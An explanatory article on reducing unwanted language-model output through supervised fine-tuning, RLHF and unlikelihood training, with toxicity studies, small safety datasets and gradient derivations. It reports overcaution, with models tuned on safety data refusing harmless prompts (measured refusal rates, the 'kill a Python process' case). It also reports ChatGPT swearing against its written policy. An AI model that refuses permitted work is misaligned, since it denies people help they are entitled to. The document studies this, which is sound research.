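# Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback for reducing unwanted outputs in language models

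## Why does a pretrained language model produce unwanted words?

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are methods for changing how a language model behaves after its first and largest round of training. A language model is a program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. In fine-tuning, developers train the model a little further on a small, chosen set of examples. In RLHF, they train it on its own answers, using a score based on people's judgements of which answers are better. Developers use both methods for many purposes, including getting a model to follow instructions and reducing unwanted output, which is any text, from a single word to a whole answer, that the developer has decided the model should not produce.

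A pretrained model, or base model, has completed only pretraining, the first round of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text, much of it from the web. People on the web insult each other, swear, and explain how to do dangerous things. A model that predicts their writing well can also produce similar text.

### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

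$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Take an invented case in which the text so far is "The referee was a complete" and the vocabulary has only four words:

| Next word | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| disgrace | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.626 |
| professional | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.230 |
| idiot | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.140 |
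| banana | −2.0 | 0.14 | 0.004 |

The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. About one time in seven, this model produces text calling the referee an idiot. Because e to any power is greater than zero, the softmax gives every word a probability above zero, so training can make a word extremely rare but can't rule it out.

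The network computes the logits using its weights, which are adjustable numbers that run into the billions in large models. Pretraining sets these weights. The training program feeds the network a stretch of real text and looks up the probability $p$ that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on that token is $-\ln p$, which is near zero when $p$ is close to 1 and large when $p$ is close to 0. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across the whole body of text.

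This procedure does not reward politeness. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of a word equals its frequency in similar contexts in the training text. Suppose that 14 of every 100 training sentences that open like the one about the referee continue with "idiot". A network that gives the word a probability of 0.14 has an average loss of 0.405 on the question of whether "idiot" comes next. A network that gives it 0.01 has an average loss of 0.653, so training will push the probability back up.

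Real text seldom repeats a context word for word, so the network has to generalise from similar contexts. After an angry forum post, it gives angry words a higher probability, even if that exact post was not in its training data.

### How often base models turn toxic

In the standard early measurement of this behaviour, *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave base models the first halves of real sentences and scored what the models wrote next. There was too much text for people to read, so they used a toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a reader is to find a text toxic.

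Their classifier was Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity separately. Google trained the toxicity model on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and calibrated it so that users can read a score of 0.7 as a 70 percent chance that the text is toxic. Gehman and colleagues counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher. The score has known faults, including that it tends to react to particular words regardless of context, but it became a common measure of toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counted 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. The service closes on 31 December 2026.

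Gehman and colleagues built the test from a large collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt. This gave them roughly 22,000 toxic prompts and 77,000 non-toxic ones. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

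| Base model | After a toxic prompt | After a non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, set to web text | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, set to Wikipedia | 82% | 44% |

The first three are early OpenAI models. CTRL accepts a control token, a label at the start of the text that sets which kind of source to imitate. GPT-3 did no better than the small version of GPT-2 in this test, although it had more than a thousand times as many weights. This fits the account of pretraining above, because a larger network predicts its training data more closely, and that data includes the insults.

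The 48 percent in the right-hand column is the chance that a base model produces at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at a non-toxic prompt. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, that would be about 2.6 percent per attempt. The true average is somewhat higher because the risk differs between prompts. Half of the original sentences were toxic as a whole, but only about 22,000 of the first halves used as prompts were. At least a third of the non-toxic prompts must therefore be the openings of human-written sentences that later turn toxic, so ordinary text would trigger toxic output less often.

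Even so, a low rate is not good enough for a product that millions of people use. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, says that even 1 toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for many applications. The paper also found that the toxicity of the model's output closely followed the toxicity of its prompt. In the human-written sentences that Gehman and colleagues collected, by contrast, a toxic first half went with a very slightly less toxic second half. A base model therefore imitates human writing imperfectly, because it matches the tone of the preceding text too closely.

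In the study, 327 prompts led every model to produce toxic text, including versions that Gehman and colleagues had altered to be less toxic. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to stop partway through a phrase, as in "full of". In web text, insults often follow at those points.

Two further results tie the toxicity to the training data. Gehman and colleagues scored the roughly 8 million documents on which OpenAI had pretrained GPT-2, and 4.3 percent of them were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. They also continued pretraining one copy of GPT-2 on toxic documents and another on non-toxic ones. With no prompt, the original model produced something toxic within 25 attempts 33 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the copy trained on toxic documents and 9 percent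 for the copy trained on non-toxic ones. The experiment is stronger evidence than the count of toxic documents, because only the data differed between the two retrained models.

All five models are long out of date, but developers still begin by training a model to predict the next token in huge collections of text, so it learns to imitate what people write.

### What developers count as unwanted

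A toxicity score covers only some of the outputs that developers want to remove. It can miss instructions for building a bomb if they are politely worded. Developers also try to suppress verbal tics, such as stock phrases and repeated apologies, which are inoffensive but tire readers.

OpenAI lists the outputs it doesn't want in a document called the Model Spec, and the 2025 edition shows that many of its rules depend on context (OpenAI, 2025). Neither users nor the companies building on the model can lift the rules against detailed instructions for making weapons or against slurs and other hateful content aimed at protected groups. The rule on hateful content does have an exception for education and analysis, so the model may quote a line of extremist propaganda to explain why it is harmful. Abuse of individuals is prohibited only by default. In one example, a short, balding computer science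 professor asks for a roast, and the approved answer makes fun of the professor's height and hairline. Profanity is allowed when the context is clearly appropriate. If a user asks for rap lyrics about cats with the f-word in every line, OpenAI wants the model to write them and marks a refusal as a violation. The 2025 edition also discourages clichés, excessive hedging and reminders that the user is talking to an AI.

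The same word can be wanted in one conversation and unwanted in the next, so someone has to decide when it is unwanted. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI acknowledges there that intelligence alone cannot settle what "helpful and safe" means, because the answer depends on values. Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at the company, said that no single set of standards will please everyone in the world, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*.

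The rules also vary with the audience and the developer. OpenAI added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour intended for Anthropic's model, Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two companies' documents in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and finds that OpenAI's consists of rules for action while Anthropic's puts more weight on character.

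The list also changes. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI replaced its rules with a new edition, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* and organised around five values, including minimising harm. Users can still override many of the defaults, as Mowshowitz notes, but OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, which in the 2025 edition had included the rule on profanity. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on each user's preferences.

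A model does not always follow its written policy. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* described ChatGPT using the f-word before the user had, in a casual chat about a television series. The reporter's colleagues and people in two Reddit threads had noticed the same thing. These reports are anecdotal and include no counts, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. One of several reasons it gives is that training can teach behaviour nobody intended.

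### Changing the weights, and the alternatives

Fine-tuning and RLHF both change the network's weights, and so change the logits. Developers can instead use a word filter, which leaves the weights alone and sets the probability of every word on a list to zero just before the program draws the next word. When Gehman and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, the share of non-toxic prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell only from 48 to 43 percent, because a model can produce toxic text without using any listed word. The filter would also have ruined the rap about cats. A developer can also place instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the conversation. These shift the logits by changing the network's input, but the weights stay the same and later text can counteract the instructions. CTRL's control token was a rough forerunner, and setting it to Wikipedia instead of web text lowered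 the rate only from 50 to 44 percent. Developers can also filter the pretraining data so that the network learns from less abusive text, but they must then decide what to discard before anyone knows how people will use the model. Gehman and colleagues warn that filtering by toxicity score could remove writing by African American authors, because classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of their dialect. Many developers combine these measures with changes to the weights.

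Developers usually change the weights after pretraining in three steps. First, they collect example answers of the kind they want and fine-tune the base model on them. Second, they ask people to compare pairs of answers and train another network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

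## How can a small curated dataset change a pretrained model's behaviour?

The first of these steps is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer pairs each example answer with a prompt and continues training the base model on the pairs. The training objective is still next-token prediction, as in pretraining, and the only change is that the model trains on a different and much smaller set of text.

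In 2021, two researchers at OpenAI tested how little text this takes. Solaiman and Dennison, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 questions and answers. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the samples came to about 120 kilobytes, against 570 gigabytes of pretraining text. That is about one part in 4.75 million. (The announcement prints a percentage that is a hundred times too small.)

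### Writing the dataset

Solaiman and Dennison first chose eight categories, including health, terrorism and political opinion, from a long list of sensitive topics. For each category, they wrote down how the model should behave. For example, it should not diagnose anyone or prescribe treatment when discussing health, and it should treat beauty and likeability as subjective when discussing human characteristics. They based their positions mainly on US law and international human rights law, and offered them as a template that other societies could replace with their own.

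They then wrote the prompts. Seventy were on broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, for example "Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?", so most of the training set did not target the model's weak spots. The number of prompts was based on trial runs with the largest model, in which punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question mostly levelled off at around 60 samples. Those are measures of form, so the trоials don't show how many samples it takes to make a model less toxic.

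A professional writer wrote the answers, which ran from 40 to 340 words. The style guide called for encyclopedic prose with no first person, anecdotes or contractions. For sensitive questions, the writer also had an outline. The outline for "Why does my boss yell?" listed joy among the many reasons people raise their voices, and the finished answer suggests taking a breath and asking for a private talk. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers wrote the samples herself. The tuned model's output was only as good as her samples and seemed more biased.

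Training took two passes, or epochs, through the 80 samples. The largest model's weights were updated after every four samples, about 40 times in all. Errors on the answer counted ten times as much as errors on the question, because the aim was to train the model to answer questions rather than write them.

To test the tuned model, Solaiman and Dennison wrote five new prompts per category, aimed at weak spots. They read the model's answers and wrote more training examples for the categories where it did badly. Ten of the 80 training examples target these weaknesses. One pairs the question "What makes a person beautiful?" with an answer about how standards differ between people, cultures and generations. Developers can repeat this process as often as they like, but Solaiman and Dennison did it once. They measured the final results on a separate set of 40 prompts.

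### What 80 samples changed

They tuned eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. For comparison, they also tuned control models on 100 neutral snippets from books and Wikipedia articles. Each model answered each test prompt three times, which gave 120 answers per model. Three raters, who did not know which model had produced an answer, scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position. These are the average ratings for the largest model:

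| Category | Base model | After 80 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The average gain is about one point, but it is very uneven, and each figure rests on only 15 answers.

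The researchers also ran the answers through Perspective API and averaged its scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, threats and insults. The tuned models averaged lower than the base models, and the control models fell in between. Both this measure and the human ratings showed the largest improvement in the largest models. The control result suggests that training on well-edited prose by itself makes a model somewhat less toxic. The control is imperfect because its snippets were not questions and answers, so some of the tuned models' advantage may come from training on the question-and-answer format rather than from the positions.

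Of the 40 test prompts, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, so memorised answers cannot explain the result. When asked how to treat cancer, the largest base model gave an answer that recommended a diet and claimed that oncologists know nothing about nutrition, while the tuned model's answer advised seeing a doctor and listed surgery, chemotherapy and radiation. When asked why sex requires consent, the base model gave an answer that swore at the questioner and called them a rapist, while the tuned model's answer rambled and included the advice "not being a dick", but did explain consent.

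Some of the tuned model's answers were still harmful. One test prompt was a child's question about sexual abuse by a teacher. The base model defended the teacher, while the tuned model identified the behaviour as grooming and suggested telling another adult or the police. But the tuned model also told the child to be "very grateful" for the chance to choose.

A word-association test showed other problems that the tuning had not fixed. Solaiman and Dennison gave each model openings such as "People would describe her as", collected 800 continuations per opening, and picked out the most common descriptive word. One base model's top word for women was a misogynistic slur, and others gave "Monster" and "Thug" for Black people. Most of the tuned models' words were milder, but two of the smaller tuned models still linked Muslims with terrorism, and two still gave a word for white supremacy as their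 top word for white people. The tuning also introduced associations that the base models had not shown, such as "Tomboy" for women and "Intelligence" for Jewish people. However, a single top word is a noisy measure. The largest tuned model's top word for men, for example, was "Computer".

The largest tuned model lost little of its general ability. Across 18 tests of arithmetic, trivia and word puzzles, it scored within one percentage point of the base model on 12 and within three points on all 18. The biggest drop was in six-digit addition, from 78.6 to 76.6 percent.

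### InstructGPT's demonstrations

A general-purpose assistant needs examples of much more than eight sensitive topics. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, screened for skill at spotting harmful text. The first stage of training used about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and some by people trying out earlier versions of the model. The contractors wrote an answer, called a demonstration, to each prompt, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on the whole set for 16 passes.

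When a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness in the training data, so this was not mainly a safety dataset. They prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only when they evaluated the finished models.

After one epoch, the model began to overfit, and further training no longer improved the loss on answers that the researchers had held back. Training would normally stop there, but people preferred the output of models that had trained for longer. This is probably because the loss measures the probability of one contractor's exact wording, whereas a reader may be just as happy with an answer in other words.

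### How many safety examples does it take?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMa on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, only 13 of which dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model then responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit.

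That result did not carry over to other models. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) compared two smaller Llama 2 models with versions tuned on the LIMA data, and the tuned versions were worse. On a test of toxic output, where 0 is the best score, the 7-billion-weight model went from 0.77 to 0.86. This is not very surprising, since 987 of the LIMA examples train the model to do what the user asks and 13 train it to decline.

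A few hundred examples aimed at safety can do much better, but adding too many can make a model overcautious. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports a large improvement from a small set of safety examples and exaggerated caution from an excessive one. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise reports that extra safety examples do not always make a model safer and can lead it to reject harmless questions.

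Researchers have since used far fewer examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, note that safety datasets for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have shrunk from 40,000 examples to about 1,000. They then tried just ten examples from each of three datasets, and the model's rate of safe responses rose from 38 percent to between 88 and 98 percent.

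However, the ten examples did not teach the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the original model had answered everything. The three tuned models answered between 30 and 52 percent, often refusing with stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". Other researchers had made the original model, s1.1-7B, by training an existing chat model to reason, and that chat model had scored 83 percent on the same safety tests. The ten examples may have restored the chat model's tendency to refuse, so the result is weak evidence about what ten examples would do to a base model.

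### Choosing the examples

The number of examples a developer needs can depend on how they are chosen. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) started with 40,000 safety examples and used its own selection method to get comparable safety from 700. Selecting examples with another model as judge took 5,616 to get similar results, and selecting by keyword took 21,566.

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to select prompts that together covered many safety-related features. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject such as biological weapons or legal loopholes. They counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. Their program then built the dataset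 one prompt at a time, always choosing the prompt that added the most new safety features per word. Without dividing by length, the program would have filled the dataset with long prompts, because they activate more features.

This gave them 1,200 harmful prompts. They added about as many harmless prompts that look harmful, using several language models. One model rewrote a harmless prompt until a second, a safety filter, flagged it. A third checked that the rewritten prompt was still harmless, and another wrote a suitable answer.

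The table compares the result with those from larger datasets, all used to tune the same Llama model. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it, so a low figure in either column lowers it.

| Training set | Examples | Safe on harmful prompts | Harmless prompts not refused | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' full set | 2,400 | 95.6% | 72.3% | 82.3 |
| Harmful prompts only | 2,400 | 97.9% | 43.5% | 60.3 |
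| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 97.7% | 48.0% | 64.3 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 98.0% | 50.8% | 67.0 |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 82.3% | 63.2% | 71.5 |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 89.3% | 71.5% | 79.4 |

The small set has a better combined score because it causes fewer needless refusals, although TRIDENT-Edge does slightly better on harmful prompts alone. Comparisons with random samples may show the effect of quantity more clearly. Going from 2,400 TRIDENT-Edge examples to all 19,000 improved safety by only 0.3 percentage points. For WildJailbreak, which has many disguised requests, using the full dataset instead of a random sample improved safety by 7 points. So extra data can help when it adds kinds of prompt that a small sample would miss.

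The wording of the answers also matters. Most safety datasets contain answers written by people or by another model. Xie and colleagues instead had the model rewrite a set of refusals in its own words before training it on them. Training on the original refusals gave a safety rate of nearly 100 percent but cut the model's average score on reasoning tests from 58 percent to 19 percent. With the rewritten refusals, the safety rate was 96 percent and the reasoning score was 49 percent.

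### Why so little data can be enough

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining. Alignment, which means training a model to behave as people want, only teaches it which style and format to use with users. A base model trained on both angry forum posts and encyclopedias can continue either. On this view, a small set of examples in an encyclopedic voice is enough to shift it towards that voice, even on subjects the examples never mention. Solaiman and Dennison had similarly suspected that GPT-3 was extrapolating from well-behaved text in its pretraining data. They added that, because the data was so broad, the same method could in theory train a model to support nearly any position.

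LIMA was meant to test the hypothesis. In a blind comparison on 300 prompts, people judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and they tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. In further experiments on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers each improved output quality, while adding more similar data had little effect.

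Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that such comparisons mostly measure style. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 15 percent of the test problems and the mathematics copy 47 percent. Yet GPT-4o, judging the answers by Zhou and colleagues' method, picked the LIMA copy's 84 percent of the time. In other experiments, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving with thousands more. Accuracy grew roughly as a power of the number of examples. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

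Part of this dispute comes from the word "superficial", which nobody had defined precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information one has to add to a pretrained model for it to reach a given score on a task:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

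Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the pretrained model's weights, and $P$ a program that can use those weights. The program has to include any examples, prompts or new weights it needs, so its length in bits lets us compare quite different methods. The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, a short program can reach the target score once the pretrained model is available.

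Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that works puts an upper limit on it. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised a 32-billion-weight model's score on school mathematics from under 30 percent to 72 percent, and one of about 150 kilobytes, not much larger than the PALMS dataset, raised it to 78 percent. This partly answers Raghavendra and colleagues, because a model can need little information to do a task well but far more to do it as well as possible. One of the smaller models needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score on the same problems.

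Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not safety. Chen and colleagues included safety in their tests and used a narrower definition of "superficial". They froze every layer of a Llama 2 base model except the last, which converts the network's internal state into logits. They then trained a change to that layer so that the model's output would match that of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's fully tuned version. This reproduced on average 58 percent of Llama 2-Chat's improvement in mathematics and 78 percent of its improvement in truthfulness. It also reproduced all of the improvement on tests of toxic and harmful output, lowering the 7-billion-weight model's toxicity score from 0.77 to 0.

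Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit "superficial" to the last layer, and they found that training only that layer was a poor way to improve mathematics. That criticism matters less for toxicity, where changing the last layer was sufficient. A more serious limitation is that Chen and colleagues copied a model that had already been extensively tuned. Their result is evidence that the change in behaviour can be shallow, but it doesn't show how many examples a developer would need to find that change.

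Chen and colleagues also tried Urial, a method that leaves all the weights unchanged and puts a few example answers in the prompt. It too reduced the toxicity score to 0, though it did slightly less well on harmful requests. Solaiman and Dennison had wondered whether examples in the prompt could replace fine-tuning, and for toxicity in these models they apparently can. The base model could already write the inoffensive answer, and after tuning it can presumably still write the toxic one. When only the last layer has changed, the rest of the network processes text exactly as before, and only the final conversion into logits prevents the toxic answer.

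## What does a weight update do to the probability of an unwanted word?

Fine-tuning and RLHF both change the weights in many small steps. We can use the softmax and a little calculus to work out how one step changes the probability of one word. This calculation shows how training can suppress a word that appears in no training example, and how penalizing one word can make a different, unwanted word more common.

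### The gradient on the logits

The loss on a token is $-\ln p$. Substituting the softmax for the probability of the target token $t$ gives

$$L = -\ln p_t = -z_t + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each logit. Raising the target's logit lowers the first term at a rate of 1. Raising any logit $z_i$ raises the second term at a rate of $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_i$. The slope is therefore

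$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit against its slope. The target's logit rises by $1 - p_t$ times the step size, and every other logit falls by that token's own probability times the step size. If the model already gives the target a probability of 0.99, almost nothing changes.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) derives the same expression for reinforcement learning, with one extra factor, the advantage. The advantage is positive for an answer that scored better than expected and negative for one that scored worse. A negative advantage reverses every sign, so the update lowers the logit of the token the model wrote and raises the logits of all other tokens.

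Take an invented model with a four-word vocabulary, and suppose that the text so far is "The meeting was a load of". The developer does not want the word "crap". The table shows the probabilities before training and after one step of size 1 on the logits. (Rounding means that some rows don't add up to exactly one.)

| Update | crap | rubbish | work | fun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
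| Towards "work" | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Against "crap" | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Against "fun" | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Towards "work" and against "crap" | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.11 |

Training towards "work" changes the four logits by −0.50, −0.25, +0.85 and −0.10. The softmax multiplies each old probability by e to the power of the change in its logit, then rescales the results to add up to one. For "crap", 0.50 × 0.607 = 0.303, and dividing by the new total of 0.939 lowers its probability from 0.50 to 0.32. A real update usually moves the logits much less, but a large step makes the pattern easier to see.

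### From the logits to the weights

The training program can't set the logits directly, because the network computes them from its weights. In the last layer, the network has a list of numbers $h$, called the hidden state, which encodes the text so far. It also has a row of weights $w_i$ for each word in the vocabulary. The logit is the two lists multiplied together entry by entry and added up, $z_i = w_i \cdot h$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes each row by

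$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h$$

The program then calculates how the loss depends on $h$, uses that to calculate how the loss depends on the weights of the previous layer, and continues back to the first layer. This procedure, called backpropagation, applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time. After calculating a slope for every weight, the program updates all the weights at the same time.

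According to *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024), if only the last layer changed, the logits would move by exactly $\eta\,|h|^2\,(y_i - p_i)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the hidden state. The same learning rate can thus have a larger effect in contexts where the hidden state has a larger norm. A step of size 1 in the table means $\eta\,|h|^2 = 1$.

### Suppression by competition

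Training towards "work" lowers the probability of "crap" from 0.50 to 0.32, although the training example does not contain "crap". Supervised fine-tuning suppresses unwanted output in this way. For example, Solaiman and Dennison's 80 samples were all good answers.

*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes the suppression of wrong tokens as implicit. The loss doesn't penalize any particular wrong token, but the probabilities must add up to one, so raising the target token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. The most probable of these always becomes less likely, because its logit falls furthest.

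A rare competing word may not lose probability at all. With a step a tenth as large, "fun" rises slightly, from 0.100 to 0.101, because "crap" and "rubbish" are pushed down more. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) finds more generally that reinforcing a low-probability token can raise the probability of other low-probability tokens. Competition is therefore dependable against an unwanted word that the model often uses in a given context, but much less so against a slur that it uses once in ten thousand times.

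### Why an update on one sentence alters others

The network uses the same row of weights to compute the logit of "crap" after every text. Suppose another sentence, such as "The lecture was a load of", has the hidden state $h'$. Training on the meeting sentence changes the logit of word $i$ after the lecture sentence by $-\eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,(h \cdot h')$. If $h \cdot h'$ is 80 percent of $h \cdot h$ and both sentences start with the same probabilities, training towards "work" lowers the probability of "crap" to 0.36 after the lecture sentence, compared with 0.32 after the meeting sentence. If $h \cdot h'$ is zero, the last layer's update does not change the probabilities after the lecture sentence.

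The earlier layers also serve every sentence, and Ren and Sutherland's formula covers all of them. For a small step, the change in the log-probabilities after some other text $x_o$, caused by training on the text $x_u$, is approximately

$$\Delta \ln p(x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u)$$

Here $G$ is the gap between prediction and target, $p - y$, on the training text. $K$ measures how much the logits for the two texts depend on the same weights in the same way, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, but hardly changes the predictions for images that look different.

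Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned six small language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights. Each of the 5,000 training examples had a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The researchers trained the models on the preferred answers and, every 25 updates, measured the probability of many other possible answers to 500 of the prompts.

The preferred answers became more probable throughout. The probability of reworded versions of them, and of the rejected answers, rose slightly at first and then fell. Random strings of words became less probable from the start. Ren and Sutherland explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. Training on one answer makes similar answers more probable through $K$, while competition for probability makes every other answer less probable. As the model gets better at predicting the preferred answer, $G$ shrinks and the first effect weakens until the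 second outweighs it. A short round of fine-tuning on good answers can therefore leave some bad ones more probable than before. In these datasets, however, the rejected answer is often the weaker of two reasonable ones, so the experiment doesn't show that slurs would also become more probable.

The probability of the preferred answers to other prompts also kept rising, even when Ren and Sutherland paired those answers with the wrong question. They suggest this is one reason fine-tuned models sometimes make things up: the model answers one question with phrases it learned for another.

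*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, which means declining or evading a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The paper tracks only the first token of the answer to keep the calculation manageable. If the network processes "How do I kill a Python process?" much like a question about killing a person, then training it to refuse the question about a person will also make it more likely to refuse the one about Python.

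### Penalising the word itself

Developers can also train on an unwanted example by reversing the sign of the update. In the table, penalizing "crap" this way lowers its probability from 0.50 to 0.33, about as much as training towards "work" did. But the penalty doesn't specify what to write instead. The other logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so "rubbish" receives 62 percent of the freed probability and becomes the most likely word.

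*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this. When a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, penalising one of them moves most of its lost probability to the others. This can help in training on reasoning problems because the probability goes to other plausible continuations, as *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) points out. For unwanted output, whether it helps depends on the next most likely word. "Rubbish" is milder than "crap", but after an angrier sentence the next most likely word might be worse than the one the developer penalised.

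In the table, combining the penalty with a good example solves this problem. The $p_i$ terms cancel, so the logit of "work" rises by 1, that of "crap" falls by 1 and the other two don't change. The probability of "crap" drops to 0.20, and most of the probability it loses goes to "work".

An early method of this combined kind was unlikelihood training. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a second term to the usual loss:

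$$L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\ln(1 - p_c)$$

where $c$ is a token that the developer wants to make less likely. They used it against repetition. One of their models, asked to continue a sentence about a song in several languages, wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row. They first penalised tokens that had already appeared in the preceding text, unless the token really was the next one. They then had the model write its own continuations and penalised the tokens in any repeated phrase.

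When the model always chose its most probable next word, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44 percent to 6 percent, compared with 0.6 percent in human text. Its accuracy at predicting the next word stayed at 39.5 percent. The second stage took only 1,500 updates. When both models used a more elaborate method of choosing words, crowdworkers in blind comparisons preferred the new model's text 82 percent of the time.

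Researchers also applied penalties of this kind to chatbots. Welleck and colleagues mention that Tianxing He and James Glass had earlier used a related method against malicious replies. Li, Roller and colleagues extended unlikelihood training to dialogue in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), using it to reduce copying, overuse of common words and logical flaws.

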